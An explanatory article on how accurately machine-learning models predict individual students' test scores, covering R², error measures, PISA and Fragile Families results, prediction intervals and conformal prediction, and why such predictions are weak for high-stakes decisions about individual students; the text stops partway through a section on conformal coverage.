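# Limits of machine-learning predictions of individual student test scores for high-stakes educational decisions

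## What it means to explain a third of the variance in test scores

A score-prediction model estimates what a student will score on a test from other facts about that student, such as earlier marks, family background or hours of study. Researchers build these models mainly to learn which circumstances go with low scores. Schools, universities and governments have also used them to make decisions about individual students. The oldest type is linear regression, which multiplies each fact by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Machine-learning models can also capture patterns in past data that a weighted sum would miss, such as an extra hour of study going with a larger gain for some students than for others.

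Researchers usually report a model's accuracy as R², the share of the variance in scores that the model explains. For models that use background, attitudes and schooling, R² is often about a third or less. Even people trained in statistics misjudge what such a figure implies for one person.

### Inputs and output

A model's inputs come mostly from questionnaires or records. Liu and Dai (2025), in *Explainable AI for Predicting and Understanding Mathematics Achievement*, used 24 questionnaire variables, including the number of books at home and weekly time spent learning mathematics. *Before the Pandemic and Generative AI* (2026) uses student records, including entry test scores and financial aid, to predict first-year college grades.

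Records usually cover far more people than questionnaires, which can ask about things that no office writes down. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Sivak and others in which data from a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than data from a large population register, largely because the survey asked people about their plans to have children.

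The model predicts one score per student, on the same scale as the test. The examples below use the scale of PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, which has an average of 500 points across OECD countries.

### Why the test uses other students

A model can fit the students in its training data better than it predicts new students, because it fits chance patterns in that data as well as real ones. *Regression*, a lesson in a machine-learning course from the French computing institute Inria, shows this effect with house prices in Ames, Iowa. A linear model had an average squared error of 997 on the houses used to fit it and 2,065 on other houses.

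Researchers therefore hold some students back, fit the model to the rest, and measure its errors only on the students they held back. In a common variant, cross-validation, they split the data into several parts and test the model on each part in turn after fitting it to the others. If a researcher tries thousands of models, picks the one that scores best on the held-out students, and then reports that score, luck inflates the result. Cantrell and colleagues, who trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome, chose the best one on one portion of the data and tested it on another.

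Measured accuracy also depends on which students a researcher holds out for testing. *Before the Pandemic and Generative AI* reports two tests. One holds out whole sending schools. The other fits the models to students who entered in 2014 and 2015 and predicts the grades of those who entered from 2016 to 2018, which is much closer to what an admissions office has to do. Even the second test doesn't fully reproduce a real forecast, because the records don't date the test scores and some of the information may have arrived too late to use. Results from a single cohort are probably even more optimistic. Cantrell and colleagues warn that their own estimates may be optimistic for this reason, since patterns in older data can fade by the time someone uses the model.

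### Five students, worked by hand

Suppose a model that was trained on data from earlier students, whose average score was 500, predicts scores for five new students. The names and numbers are invented.

| Student | Actual score | Predicted score | Residual | Residual squared | Distance from 500, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 400 | 500 | −100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Ben | 450 | 480 | −30 | 900 | 2,500 |
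| Chloe | 500 | 440 | +60 | 3,600 | 0 |
| Dev | 550 | 520 | +30 | 900 | 2,500 |
| Ema | 600 | 560 | +40 | 1,600 | 10,000 |
| Total | | | 0 | 17,000 | 25,000 |

The residual is the actual score minus the predicted score. Writing $y_i$ for a student's actual score and $\hat{y}_i$ for the prediction:

$$e_i = y_i - \hat{y}_i$$

Ana did 100 points worse than the model predicted, and Chloe did 60 points better.

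The last column has nothing to do with the model. It measures how far the scores spread around their average, $\bar{y}$, and the standard deviation (SD) turns that spread back into points. For $n$ students:

$$\text{SD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

The standard deviation (SD) here is the square root of 25,000 ÷ 5, or about 71 points. Variance is the SD squared. PISA's designers set its scale so that the SD across OECD countries was 100.

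R² compares two ways of guessing. Someone who knew nothing about the five students could predict 500 for each of them and would run up a total squared error of 25,000. The model's total is 17,000. R² is the proportion of the squared error that the model removes:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2} = 1 - \frac{17{,}000}{25{,}000} = 0.32$$

This model explains 32 percent of the variance, close to a third. A perfect model would have an R² of 1, and predicting the average for everyone gives 0. In a real test the average has to come from the training students, because nobody knows the new students' average in advance. *The out-of-sample $R^2$* (2023) points out that R² can also fall below zero on held-out students, with no lower limit. When Cantrell and colleagues tried to predict 484 outcomes for American 15-year-olds and their families from data collected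 up to age nine, their chosen model did no better than the average for 31 percent of the outcomes.

Squared points are hard to picture. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the residuals, ignoring their sign:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |y_i - \hat{y}_i|$$

The model's predictions for the five students miss by an average of 260 ÷ 5, or 52 points. Guessing 500 for everyone would have missed by an average of 60 points. In this example, the model removes 32 percent of the squared error but shortens the average miss by only 13 percent.

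The last measure is the correlation, ρ, which captures how closely predicted and actual scores rise and fall together. Let $a_i$ be a student's actual score minus the average actual score, and $p_i$ the student's predicted score minus the average prediction:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i a_i p_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2 \times \sum_i p_i^2}}$$

The numerator is 8,000 and the denominator is about 14,142, so ρ is 0.57, the square root of 0.32. ρ equals the square root of the share of variance explained whenever a model is well calibrated, meaning that its predictions are neither too high or low overall nor too spread out or bunched together.

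On the data used to fit a regression, R² equals the square of the correlation between predicted and actual scores. *Designing for Prediction* (Tipton, 2026) shows that this does not generally hold on held-out cases. In the toy example, adding 50 points to all five predictions leaves the correlation at 0.57, because the predictions still rise and fall with the actual scores exactly as before. But the squared errors now total 29,500, and R² drops to −0.18. When a paper reports only a correlation, the square of that correlation is the highest that R² could be.

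### Two common misreadings

An R² of one third means that the model explains a third of the variance in scores, not that it is right for a third of the students. In the example, it predicts no student's score exactly. *The Coefficient of Determination*, a MacEwan University textbook chapter, warns against the same mistake. In its data, age explains about 94 percent of the variation in the prices of 15 used cars, and a common mistake is to conclude that 94 percent of the cars sit exactly on the fitted line.

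R² describes the whole group, so an R² of 0.32 does not mean that the model gets a third of each student's score right. The improvement over guessing the average of 500 for everyone can vary widely between students. The model cuts the error for Ema from 100 points to 40 and leaves Ana's unchanged. It raises Chloe's from 0 to 60, because her score was exactly 500. R² combines these results and does not show which students' predictions improved and which got worse.

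Specialists make related mistakes. In *Econometrics and decision making*, Soyer and Hogarth (2010) sent academic economists the results of a simple regression, in the usual journal format, and asked about the outcomes of individual people. One question asked for the chance that a person's outcome would exceed a value just below the average predicted for such people. The correct answer was 51 percent, but 60 percent of those shown a regression with an R² of 0.50 put the chance above 80 percent. Answers hardly changed when the R² was 0.25. The economists had mistaken a precise estimate of the average effect for a precise prediction about the individual. Those who saw only a scatter plot, with no statistics, did much better, though they complained of having too little information. Only 9 percent of the people invited completed the survey, so the exact percentages warrant some caution. In *An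 illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues later ran three randomised experiments on this confusion and found that it can seriously distort how people, including experts, read scientific findings.

The opposite error is to treat a low R² as proof of a bad model. University of Virginia Library's *Is R-squared Useless* demonstrates by simulation that R² can be as low as one likes when every assumption of the model is correct, simply because the outcome varies a great deal for reasons outside the model. A model with an R² of one third may describe the average relationship between family background and scores very well. (The word "explains" promises nothing about causes, either. Books at home can help to predict a score without having raised it.)

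### Four uses for the same model

How much the error in one student's prediction matters depends on how the prediction is used. The least demanding use is identifying risk factors, which are characteristics associated with lower average scores, whether or not they cause them. A researcher doing this needs the pattern across thousands of students and doesn't have to look at any one student's prediction.

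Using predictions to inform policy for groups is slightly more demanding. A ministry might compare districts or types of school to see where low scores are likely to concentrate. This comparison relies on averages of many predictions, in which errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The five predictions above have an average of 500, the same as the students' actual average, although the typical error was 52 points. The errors don't cancel if the model's predictions are consistently too high or too low for a whole group.

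Offering extra help is the first use that singles out individuals. Many schools run early warning systems, which flag students who seem likely to fail or drop out so that staff can step in. *Large scale study of primary school student performance* (2025) explores such a system, using pupils' activity on a learning platform and their social background to predict whether they will reach the expected level in English. It also examines how early the system can give a warning, since earlier predictions are based on less information. Prediction errors can send help to the wrong student. If a school had one tutoring place and followed the toy model, it would choose Chloe, who has the lowest prediction, and overlook Ana, who has the lowest score. But the offer does Chloe little harm, and a teacher who notices Ana struggling can still add her later.

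Ranking or selecting students requires the most accurate individual predictions, because a student's position depends on small differences between predicted scores. A programme with three places would take Ema, Dev and Ana and turn away Chloe, who went on to score 100 points more than Ana.

The stakes also tend to be highest in selection. An Ohio University glossary defines a high-stakes test as one whose results have "important, direct consequences for individuals, programs, or institutions". The Congressional Research Service's *Basic Concepts and Technical Considerations in Educational Assessment* ties the stakes to the decision that follows: a state exit exam is high-stakes if it determines whether a student receives a diploma, while a check on whether students are on track may be low-stakes. The stakes of a prediction likewise depend on the decision it informs. A high-stakes decision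 is one with large consequences for a single student, such as admission, a final grade, placement in an academic track or the loss of a place. Offering extra tutoring is seldom high-stakes, but moving a child into a lower track is, even if the programme is described as help.

Liu and Dai recommended using predictions with an R² of about one third for identifying general risk factors and supporting policy, "rather than precisely ranking individual students". They therefore excluded selection. R² alone is not enough to judge whether they were right to do so, because that depends on how large the errors are for one student and on what a school would otherwise use to decide.

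## How accurately models predict students' scores

The accuracy of a score prediction depends mainly on the data the model has about the student. Models in ten countries that used questionnaire answers collected alongside a test explained 21 to 38 percent of the variance in scores. Models that used childhood data to predict school grades six years later explained less than 20 percent of the variance. One model that used students' grades from the previous semester explained about 70 percent.

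### Mathematics scores in ten countries

The ten-country figures come from Liu and Dai, who analysed the 2018 PISA mathematics scores of 67,329 students. They chose countries that differ widely in wealth, culture and average results. PISA publishes several plausible scores for each student to reflect the uncertainty in its measurement, and Liu and Dai predicted the first of them.

The 24 inputs fall into three groups of eight. The student measures included gender and how much effort the student reported putting into the PISA test. The family measures covered parents' education, possessions and an overall index of socioeconomic status. The remaining eight described school life as students saw it, such as discipline in lessons and the teacher's enthusiasm. Most questions had few missing answers, but some items on engagement and motivation were missing answers from 20 to 30 percent of students.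 Liu and Dai filled each gap with a weighted combination of the answers from the five most similar students.

The researchers compared four models. Linear regression was the baseline. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts students into groups with a series of questions, such as whether they study for more than ten hours a week. CatBoost also uses decision trees but builds them one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The fourth model was a small neural network, which passes the inputs through layers of simple calculations and adjusts the weights in those calculations during training.

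Liu and Dai randomly assigned 70 percent of each country's students to the training data and kept the other 30 percent for testing. They trained each model on all ten countries together, with the student's country as one of the inputs, and then measured accuracy separately for each country.

| Country | Linear regression, R² | Linear regression, MAE | Most accurate model | Its R² | Its MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
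| Hungary | 0.29 | 57.3 | Random forest | 0.38 | 53.9 |
| Philippines | 0.28 | 50.4 | Random forest | 0.38 | 46.6 |
| Japan | 0.18 | 63.7 | Random forest | 0.32 | 57.4 |
| Chile | 0.28 | 58.1 | Random forest | 0.31 | 56.4 |
| Taiwan | 0.24 | 69.2 | Random forest | 0.31 | 66.8 |
| Argentina | 0.26 | 56.2 | Random forest | 0.29 | 54.9 |
| United States | 0.20 | 64.7 | Neural network | 0.27 | 62.7 |
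| Italy | 0.19 | 62.1 | Random forest | 0.25 | 59.8 |
| South Korea | 0.17 | 70.0 | Random forest | 0.24 | 67.0 |
| Finland | 0.17 | 57.2 | Random forest | 0.21 | 55.6 |
| Average | 0.23 | 60.9 | | 0.30 | 58.1 |

The best model in each country explained an average of 30 percent of the variance in students' scores, compared with 23 percent for linear regression. The average error fell only slightly, from 60.9 to 58.1 points. Choosing the best model after seeing the test results slightly overstates its accuracy, but the random forest alone still explained 29 percent on average.

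The random forest explained more of the variance in Taiwan than in Finland, but its average error was 11 points larger in Taiwan. R² is relative to the spread of scores, so a higher R² in one country doesn't mean that predictions there are closer to students' actual scores. Together, the two columns imply that scores varied much more in Taiwan.

Liu and Dai's discussion of these results differs from their table in several places, though none of the errors changes the overall range. They report an R² of about 0.38 for the random forest in Japan, but the table has 0.32. They give the two tree-based models values of 0.29 to 0.31 in Argentina and the United States, but the table has 0.24 and 0.22 for the United States, where the neural network did best. They also describe linear regression as the least accurate model in every country, although the neural network did worse in Chile, Finland, Italy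 and Taiwan.

A more important inconsistency is that the paper warns against ranking individual students but calls CatBoost "very effective at ranking students" in Argentina and Chile, where its R² was 0.27 and 0.29. Those values fit the warning better than the claim of effectiveness.

The study also tested its models on students from the same year as the students used to train them, so it didn't forecast future scores. One of the inputs, effort on the test, can't be known until the student has taken the test. Effort was a strong predictor in most countries, so a model limited to what a school could learn beforehand from the same questionnaire would probably be less accurate. However, the inputs didn't include earlier test scores or school marks, which schools usually have and which tend to be much more informative than anything in a background questionnaire.

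### Predicting grades six years ahead

Cantrell and colleagues' attempt to predict 484 outcomes, discussed earlier, was a harder task. Their data came from the Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study, which has followed children born in large American cities between 1998 and 2000 and deliberately included many with unmarried parents. Interviewers collected information at birth and at ages one, three, five and nine, which after cleaning provided more than 15,000 variables for predicting outcomes at age 15.

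The median R² across all the outcomes was 0.03. R² was higher for the school outcomes, but they were still hard to predict. It was 0.17 for grade point average at age 15 (95 percent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.21), 0.14 for whether a student had ever taken honours courses, and 0.20 for whether the student had ever been suspended or expelled. Some outcomes were far more predictable, including the young person's height (0.62) and the household's income (0.53), so the method could find strong patterns where the data contained them.

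Cantrell and colleagues also compared their complex procedure with a model that used only one variable, the one with the strongest linear relationship to the outcome. The complex procedure increased the share of variance explained by a median of 1 percentage point across all outcomes, and by a median of 6 points among the tenth of outcomes that were easiest to predict. For 31 percent of outcomes, the one-variable model was more accurate. Grades were a partial exception, as the complex procedure explained 17 percent of their variance, compared with 7 percent for the one-variable model.

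An earlier competition with the same families, the Fragile Families Challenge (Salganik et al., 2020), produced much the same result. Hundreds of researchers tried to predict six outcomes at age 15. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) reports that the organisers received 160 submissions, which used methods ranging from conventional statistics to machine learning. The best R² was 0.19 for grades, 0.23 for household material hardship, and 0.03 for a parent's job loss. The winners only modestly outperformed a linear regression with four variables chosen by a specialist in the field.

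The competition's rankings were also unstable. When the organisers repeatedly resampled the evaluation data, the top model for grades changed more than half the time. The organisers chose the winners using the same data that produced the final scores, so 0.19 may slightly overstate accuracy. Cantrell and colleagues avoided that problem, and their 0.17 for grades is statistically indistinguishable from the competition's result.

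The six-year wait probably explains part of the gap between 0.17 here and 0.30 in PISA, but the two studies differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. The PISA models were trained on tens of thousands of students, while Cantrell and colleagues used about 2,100 families, half of their sample, and kept the other half for a final check. PISA is also a standardised test, whereas grades depend partly on how each teacher marks.

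### What makes predictions more accurate

The most reliable way to improve a prediction is to add an earlier measurement of the same thing. In an example from outside school, Cantrell and colleagues predicted children's height at 15 from sex alone, with an R² of 0.33. Adding each child's height percentile at age nine raised the R² to 0.62, which matched the best of their complex models.

The survey hadn't collected grade point averages at age nine or younger, so there were no earlier grades from which to predict grades at 15. Colleges and schools often do have earlier grades. Sonkhanani, Chibaya and Nyirenda (2026), in *Machine Learning Grade Prediction Using Students' Grades and Demographics*, predicted second-semester grades for 4,424 students from their first-semester grades and facts such as age, parental education and scholarship status. Linear regression reached an R² of 0.705, a random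 forest reached 0.68, and a single decision tree reached 0.62 after tuning.

An earlier grade is so useful because it reflects much that a questionnaire misses. If a student has an unusually good teacher or gives up easily, the first-semester grade is likely to reflect that, even if nobody has recorded the reason. Up-to-date records of students' work on a learning platform may help in the same way.

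Sonkhanani and colleagues gave every algorithm the same inputs, so their 0.705 doesn't show how much of the accuracy came from the earlier grades and how much from the other facts. They describe the students as secondary pupils, but the records include marital status and whether the student was in debt, which are more usual in college records. The prediction also covered only a single semester, and the same grades would probably be less useful for predicting results several years later.

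Cantrell and colleagues expect accuracy to decline over longer periods, as small differences between people widen and unexpected events intervene, but they call for more research on how quickly this happens. They note that public agencies often predict only weeks or months ahead. A school can shorten the prediction period by waiting for more recent marks, but it then has less time to help the student.

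Outcomes that average several measurements are also easier to predict. Cantrell and colleagues found a median R² of 0.06 for scales that combined several survey questions, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes. They had expected this because chance variation in individual answers partly cancels out when the answers are combined. For the same reason, a student's average over many subjects should be easier to predict than their score in one subject.

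It's less clear how much newer methods will add. Cantrell and colleagues think that tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, which are trained in advance on a wide variety of prediction tasks, might improve on the methods they used. They also mention newer approaches based on language models. They tested neither, and say it remains unknown how well these methods perform on data like theirs. Any gain would have to come from using the available information better, since a new algorithm can't recover facts that nobody recorded and that can't be inferred from the other variables.

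### Why 90 percent accuracy is not an R² of 0.9

In many studies, the model predicts whether a student will score above or below a cutoff, rather than the score itself. These studies report the percentage of students for whom the model was right, usually called accuracy. This number looks much more impressive than R², and it differs from R² in two ways.

A model with no information about the students has an R² of 0, but if half of them score above the cutoff, it will still classify half of them correctly by chance. Accuracy also ignores how far a prediction is from the actual score. If a student scores 505 and the cutoff is 500, a prediction of 700 counts as correct and a prediction of 499 counts as wrong.

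Under a simplifying assumption, one measure can be converted to the other. Suppose that actual and predicted scores jointly follow a normal distribution (the two-variable version of the bell curve), that the model is well calibrated, and that the line is at the average. Then the share of students on the correct side depends only on the correlation between actual and predicted scores, with the arcsine in radians:

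$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

An R² of 0.30 means a correlation of 0.55, which gives an accuracy of 68 percent. Other values work out as follows.

| R² | Correlation | Students on the correct side of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.17 | 0.41 | 64% |
| 0.30 | 0.55 | 68% |
| 0.38 | 0.62 | 71% |
| 0.70 | 0.84 | 82% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 90% |

The same model can therefore be described as explaining 30 percent of the variance in scores or as 68 percent accurate. By this conversion, 90 percent accuracy requires an R² of about 0.9, far higher than even the model that used first-semester grades achieved.

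One recent result is hard to believe. *A Multi-level Analysis of Factors Associated with Student Performance* (Tertulino and Alencar, 2025) used data from SAEB, Brazil's national test of basic education, to predict whether students would score above or below the average in Portuguese and mathematics combined. The models used 17 variables about students, teachers, principals and schools. A random forest was right for 90.2 percent of the records in the test data, while three other tree-based models trained on the same variables were right for only 62 to 64 percent.

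Tertulino and Alencar say they ran the three weaker models with default settings. Tuning might have narrowed the gap, but settings alone seem unlikely to account for 26 percentage points. A more likely explanation is that some students appeared in both the training and the test data. The researchers joined student records to teacher records by school and class. If a class had several teachers, this would have created several rows for each student, with the same score and nearly the same inputs. A random split would then have put some of these rows in the training data and others in the test data, so a random forest could have predicted test scores from matching training rows. The forest was right for 99.98 percent of its training records, so it had memorised them, and the published procedure lists no step for removing duplicates. This explanation is inferred from the description of the method,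 and checking it would require rerunning the analysis with all of each student's rows in either the training or the test data.

The three weaker results are much closer to the rest of the evidence. Under the assumption above, their accuracy of 62 to 64 percent corresponds to an R² of roughly 0.15 to 0.19.

Even without any such error, accuracy can mislead when most students get the same result. Sonkhanani and colleagues also predicted who would pass, and their best models were right for 94.6 percent of the test students. Their other published figures are consistent with a test group of 443 students, of whom 356 passed. If so, predicting a pass for everybody would have been right for 80 percent. The models predicted a pass for 18 of the 87 students who failed, about one in five, and those errors matter more than overall accuracy to a school that wants to find students in difficulty.

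### Why so much variance stays unexplained

A low R² can have several causes with different remedies. The algorithm may be too crude, or have too few students to learn from, to make full use of its inputs. The inputs may omit important factors that could have been measured. Or the outcome may depend on events that nobody could have known about when making the prediction. Data from more students would help with the first problem and better questions with the second, but the only remedy for the third is making the prediction later, after those events have happened.

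Freiesleben and Zezulka use the Fragile Families Challenge to show how hard it is to tell these causes apart. A shortage of data is a plausible cause, because the competition had 12,942 variables but only 4,242 families, some of whom the organisers had to reserve for testing. A model trained on such data will find many coincidental patterns. Poor modelling is less likely to be the main cause, because many teams tried very different methods.

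A shortage of students is a much weaker explanation for the PISA results. Liu and Dai had data on more than 67,000 students and used only 24 inputs, but their best models still left about 70 percent of the variance unexplained. The Brazilian data had nearly 6.5 million records, though possibly with many duplicates, and three of the four models did no better. Cantrell and colleagues also note that larger samples bring diminishing returns. Giving the same questionnaire to more students would therefore probably not change the PISA results much.

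Missing and poorly measured variables better explain the PISA results. Liu and Dai themselves mention personality, teaching quality and curriculum differences. The high R² that Sonkhanani and colleagues obtained with earlier grades also supports this explanation, although their students and outcome were different. If grades depended mostly on luck from one semester to the next, earlier grades could not have predicted later ones so well.

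Interviews also provide some direct evidence of what the models miss. Lundberg and colleagues (2024), whose work Freiesleben and Zezulka summarise, interviewed 40 families from the Fragile Families Challenge data, focusing on teenagers whose grades the models had predicted badly. In some cases the survey covered the right topic but recorded the answer wrongly or too coarsely. In others it left the topic out. One teenager, for example, did better than predicted thanks to a strong network of support outside the immediate family, which the survey hadn't covered. In still other cases, something important happened after the last survey, so even a perfect questionnaire would have missed it.

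Such later events can't explain the PISA results, since the questionnaire and the test were part of the same round of data collection. But a student may still have a bad day or get an unlucky set of questions, so part of the unexplained variance is error in the test score itself, which no information about the student could predict.

Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that the competition does not show life outcomes to be inherently unpredictable. They point out that the people whose outcomes were being predicted were poorer than the general American population, and that adolescence is an unusually changeable period. Another study they cite predicted the hourly wages of people in their forties with an R² of 0.53. They do, however, consider it well supported that predictions about individuals are very likely to be poor with the data researchers and agencies typically have, particularly for young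 people and marginalised groups.

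## How wide the error is for one student

On a scale with a standard deviation of 100, predictions from a model that explains a third of the variance will be off by at least 100 points for more than one student in five. The 95 percent prediction interval, the range expected to contain 95 percent of students' scores, extends about 160 points either side of the prediction. With no model, the best guess for every student would be the average, and the interval would extend 196 points either side.

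### From R² to points

Dividing both totals in the formula for R² by the number of students doesn't change the result, but it turns the squared distances from the average into the variance of the scores. It also turns the squared residuals into the variance of the residuals, provided that the residuals average zero. The variance of the residuals is therefore the variance of the scores multiplied by 1 − R², and taking square roots gives the typical error in points:

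$$\text{residual SD} = \text{SD} \times \sqrt{1 - R^2}$$

The scores of the five invented students in the worked example had an SD of 70.7 points, so the formula gives an error of 70.7 × √0.68, or 58.3 points. Calculating the error directly from their residuals gives the same answer.

With an SD of 100 and an R² of one third, the residual SD is about 82 points. If the residuals follow a normal distribution, 95 percent of them lie within 1.96 residual SDs of zero, which gives the 160 points. The table applies the same steps to other values of R².

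| R² | Residual SD | 95% prediction interval | Narrower than with no model by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | ±196 | |
| 0.17 | 91 | ±179 | 9% |
| 0.30 | 84 | ±164 | 16% |
| 0.33 | 82 | ±160 | 18% |
| 0.38 | 79 | ±154 | 21% |
| 0.70 | 55 | ±107 | 45% |
| 0.75 | 50 | ±98 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 32 | ±62 | 68% |

The error shrinks slowly at first because it is proportional to the square root of the unexplained variance. A model that explains a third of the variance in scores reduces the error by only 18 percent, and a model needs an R² of 0.75 to cut the error in half.

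The OECD divides the PISA mathematics scale into six proficiency levels, which describe the kinds of tasks that students can complete. According to the OECD's *PISA 2018 Results (Volume I)*, Level 1 starts at 358 points and Level 6 at 669, and each level in between is about 62 points wide. For a student with a predicted score of 500, in the lower part of Level 3, a margin of 160 points either way gives an interval from 340 to 660, which runs from below Level 1 to near the top of Level 5.

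There is about a 29 percent chance that this student is actually at Level 3, compared with 24 percent for a student about whom nothing is known. There is about a 26 percent chance that the prediction is off by at least two levels.

### Checking the formula against real predictions

The formula assumes that errors follow a bell curve, and Liu and Dai's results for ten countries can be used to test that. If the errors are normally distributed, the MAE is about 0.8 times their SD, so the expected MAE can be calculated from a model's R² and the SD of scores in that country. The table compares the expected MAE with the one Liu and Dai reported for the most accurate model in each country, using the OECD's published SDs of scores.

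| Country | SD of scores | R² | MAE from the formula | Reported MAE | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 91 | 0.38 | 57.2 | 53.9 | ±140 |
| Philippines | 78 | 0.38 | 49.0 | 46.6 | ±120 |
| Japan | 86 | 0.32 | 56.6 | 57.4 | ±139 |
| Chile | 85 | 0.31 | 56.3 | 56.4 | ±138 |
| Taiwan | 100 | 0.31 | 66.3 | 66.8 | ±163 |
| Argentina | 84 | 0.29 | 56.5 | 54.9 | ±139 |
| United States | 92 | 0.27 | 62.7 | 62.7 | ±154 |
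| Italy | 94 | 0.25 | 65.0 | 59.8 | ±160 |
| South Korea | 100 | 0.24 | 69.6 | 67.0 | ±171 |
| Finland | 82 | 0.21 | 58.2 | 55.6 | ±143 |

The formula gives an average MAE of 59.7 points, compared with a reported average of 58.1. The largest gap, in Italy, is about 5 points. Some difference is unsurprising because the spread of scores among the students in Liu and Dai's test data may not match the OECD's estimate for the whole country.

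Most of these intervals are narrower than ±160, even though most of the models explained less than a third of the variance, because scores vary less within one country than across countries pooled together. The SD of 100 comes from pooling the 30 countries that belonged to the OECD in 2003, while the average SD within a member country was 91 in 2018. With an SD of 91 and an R² of one third, the interval would be ±146.

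Liu and Dai describe scores in Taiwan, Japan and South Korea as more compact than those in the other countries, but the OECD's figures show that Taiwan and South Korea have the widest spreads of the ten.

### Why high scorers get moderate predictions

A well-calibrated model's predictions vary much less than the scores. If the scores have an SD of 100, their variance is 10,000, which splits into the part the model explains and the part left in the residuals. If the model explains a third, its predictions have a variance of 3,333 and an SD of about 58. The predictions bunch towards the average, which statisticians call shrinkage.

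As a result, the model underestimates most students with very high scores and overestimates most with very low ones. If actual and predicted scores are related in a straight line, the average prediction for students with an actual score of $y$ is:

$$\text{average prediction} = \bar{y} + R^2 (y - \bar{y})$$

When the average score is 500 and R² is one third, the average prediction is 567 for students who score 700 and 433 for students who score 300.

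Students with a predicted score of 567 score 567 on average, so the prediction is not too low for them as a group. Only a few score as high as 700, and the model cannot identify those few because its inputs don't include whatever set them apart.

Liu and Dai make CatBoost's errors in Argentina and Chile look much smaller. They suggest that a student who scored 700 might get a prediction of 680, and one who scored 300 a prediction of 320. Errors that small would be typical of a model with an R² of about 0.9. CatBoost's R² was 0.27 in Argentina and 0.29 in Chile, where the average scores were 379 and 417. By the formula, students scoring 700 would get an average prediction of about 466 in Argentina and 499 in Chile. These figures are rough, since hardly anyone in either country scores 700, but both are far below 680.

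The study attributes the underestimates partly to a shortage of students at the extremes. More students would help a model learn the pattern there, but shrinkage would remain even with unlimited data, because the inputs don't capture everything that affects a student's score.

If a school stretched the predictions until they varied as much as real scores, they would look more realistic but be less accurate, because stretching exaggerates the model's errors along with the real differences it captures. With an R² of one third, stretching would raise the residual SD from 82 to 92 points and cut R² to about 0.15.

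### The average of a group and the score of one student

Some published intervals are far narrower than ±160 because they describe an average. Suppose that 1,000 students gave exactly the same answers to a questionnaire, and that their scores vary around their average with an SD of 82. A researcher could estimate that average to within about 5 points:

$$1.96 \times \frac{82}{\sqrt{1{,}000}} \approx 5$$

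The next student with the same answers could still score 160 points above or below the average. With 100,000 students, the researcher would know the average to within half a point, but the interval for the next student would still be ±160, because more data doesn't reduce how much students' scores vary around the average. The economists whom Soyer and Hogarth surveyed mistakenly read the narrow interval for the average as if it applied to one person.

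For a class of 25, the same calculation gives ±32 points around the class's average prediction, assuming the prediction errors are independent. But students in one class share a teacher, so if the model has no data about the teacher, its errors for them will tend to go in the same direction, and the true interval will be wider.

### Intervals that don't assume a bell curve

The ±160 figure depends on the errors following a normal distribution and having the same spread for every student. Conformal prediction needs neither assumption. It sets the width of the interval using the model's errors on students whose scores are already known. *Conformal Prediction using Conditional Histograms* (2021) notes that the method works with any machine-learning model, however opaque.

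*Making learning more transparent using conformalized performance prediction* (2020) describes a simple version, split conformal regression. Applied to test scores, it has four steps:

1. Divide the students with known scores into a training group and a calibration group.
2. Train the model on the training group only.
3. Predict a score for each student in the calibration group, and list the sizes of the errors from smallest to largest.
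4. Find the error that is large enough to cover 95 percent of cases, and add and subtract it from the prediction for each new student.

With 999 students in the calibration group, step 4 picks the 950th smallest error. If the new student comes from the same population as the 999, the new student's error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when all the errors are ranked together. The chance that it is no larger than the 950th is therefore 950 in 1,000, or 95 percent. With 19 students the rule has to use the largest error, and with fewer than 19 it cannot guarantee 95 percent.

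The intervals depend on the new student coming from the same population as the students whose errors were used to set them. A small experiment in *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) confirmed that intervals can be badly wrong when this condition fails. This could easily happen in schools. For example, if this year's exam is harder than last year's, a range based on last year's errors will be wrong.

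Quantile regression instead lets the width of the interval vary from student to student. An ordinary model predicts the average score for students with certain characteristics, while a quantile model predicts a percentile, such as the score that 97.5 percent of those students would fall below. To set this upper limit, training penalizes each point a student scores above it 39 times as heavily as each point a student scores below it. A second model, trained with the penalties reversed, predicts the 2.5th percentile, and the two limits form the interval.

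These limits can fit chance patterns in the training data and then cover too few new students. Researchers can correct this with a conformal step, in which they measure how far the scores in a calibration group fall inside or outside the limits, then widen or narrow all the intervals by the amount needed to reach the target coverage.

*Valid prediction intervals for regression problems* (2021) compared methods of this kind on many data sets, with a target coverage of 90 percent. One data set, named "star", almost certainly comes from Tennessee's Student Teacher Achievement Ratio project, an experiment on class size. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (2026) also cites the project's data. On "star", intervals from quantile regression covered only 83.8 percent of cases. Adding the conformal step raised coverage to 90.4 percent.

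A method called dropout did much worse. It makes repeated predictions with random parts of a neural network switched off and measures uncertainty by how much those predictions vary. Its intervals covered 30.9 percent of cases before the conformal step and 90.5 percent after it. A likely reason is that variation between a network's predictions reflects uncertainty about the average score for similar students and leaves out most of the differences between those students.

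Good coverage alone doesn't make an interval useful, since guessing 500 ± 196 for every student also covers 95 percent of scores. The width depends on how well the model predicts. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* found that models with greater predictive power also tended to give better intervals. For small samples, simulations in *Conformal prediction intervals for the individual treatment effect* (2020) showed that a simple model can give narrower intervals than a complex one, even when the simple model assumes the wrong form for the relationship. For a model with an R² of one third and roughly normal errors, the conformal method would again give about ±160.

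### When 95 percent overall means 80 percent for some

The conformal guarantee covers the population as a whole, but it doesn't extend to people with a particular set of characteristics. *Conformal prediction intervals for the individual treatment effect* describes this limit for medical patients, and it also applies to students.

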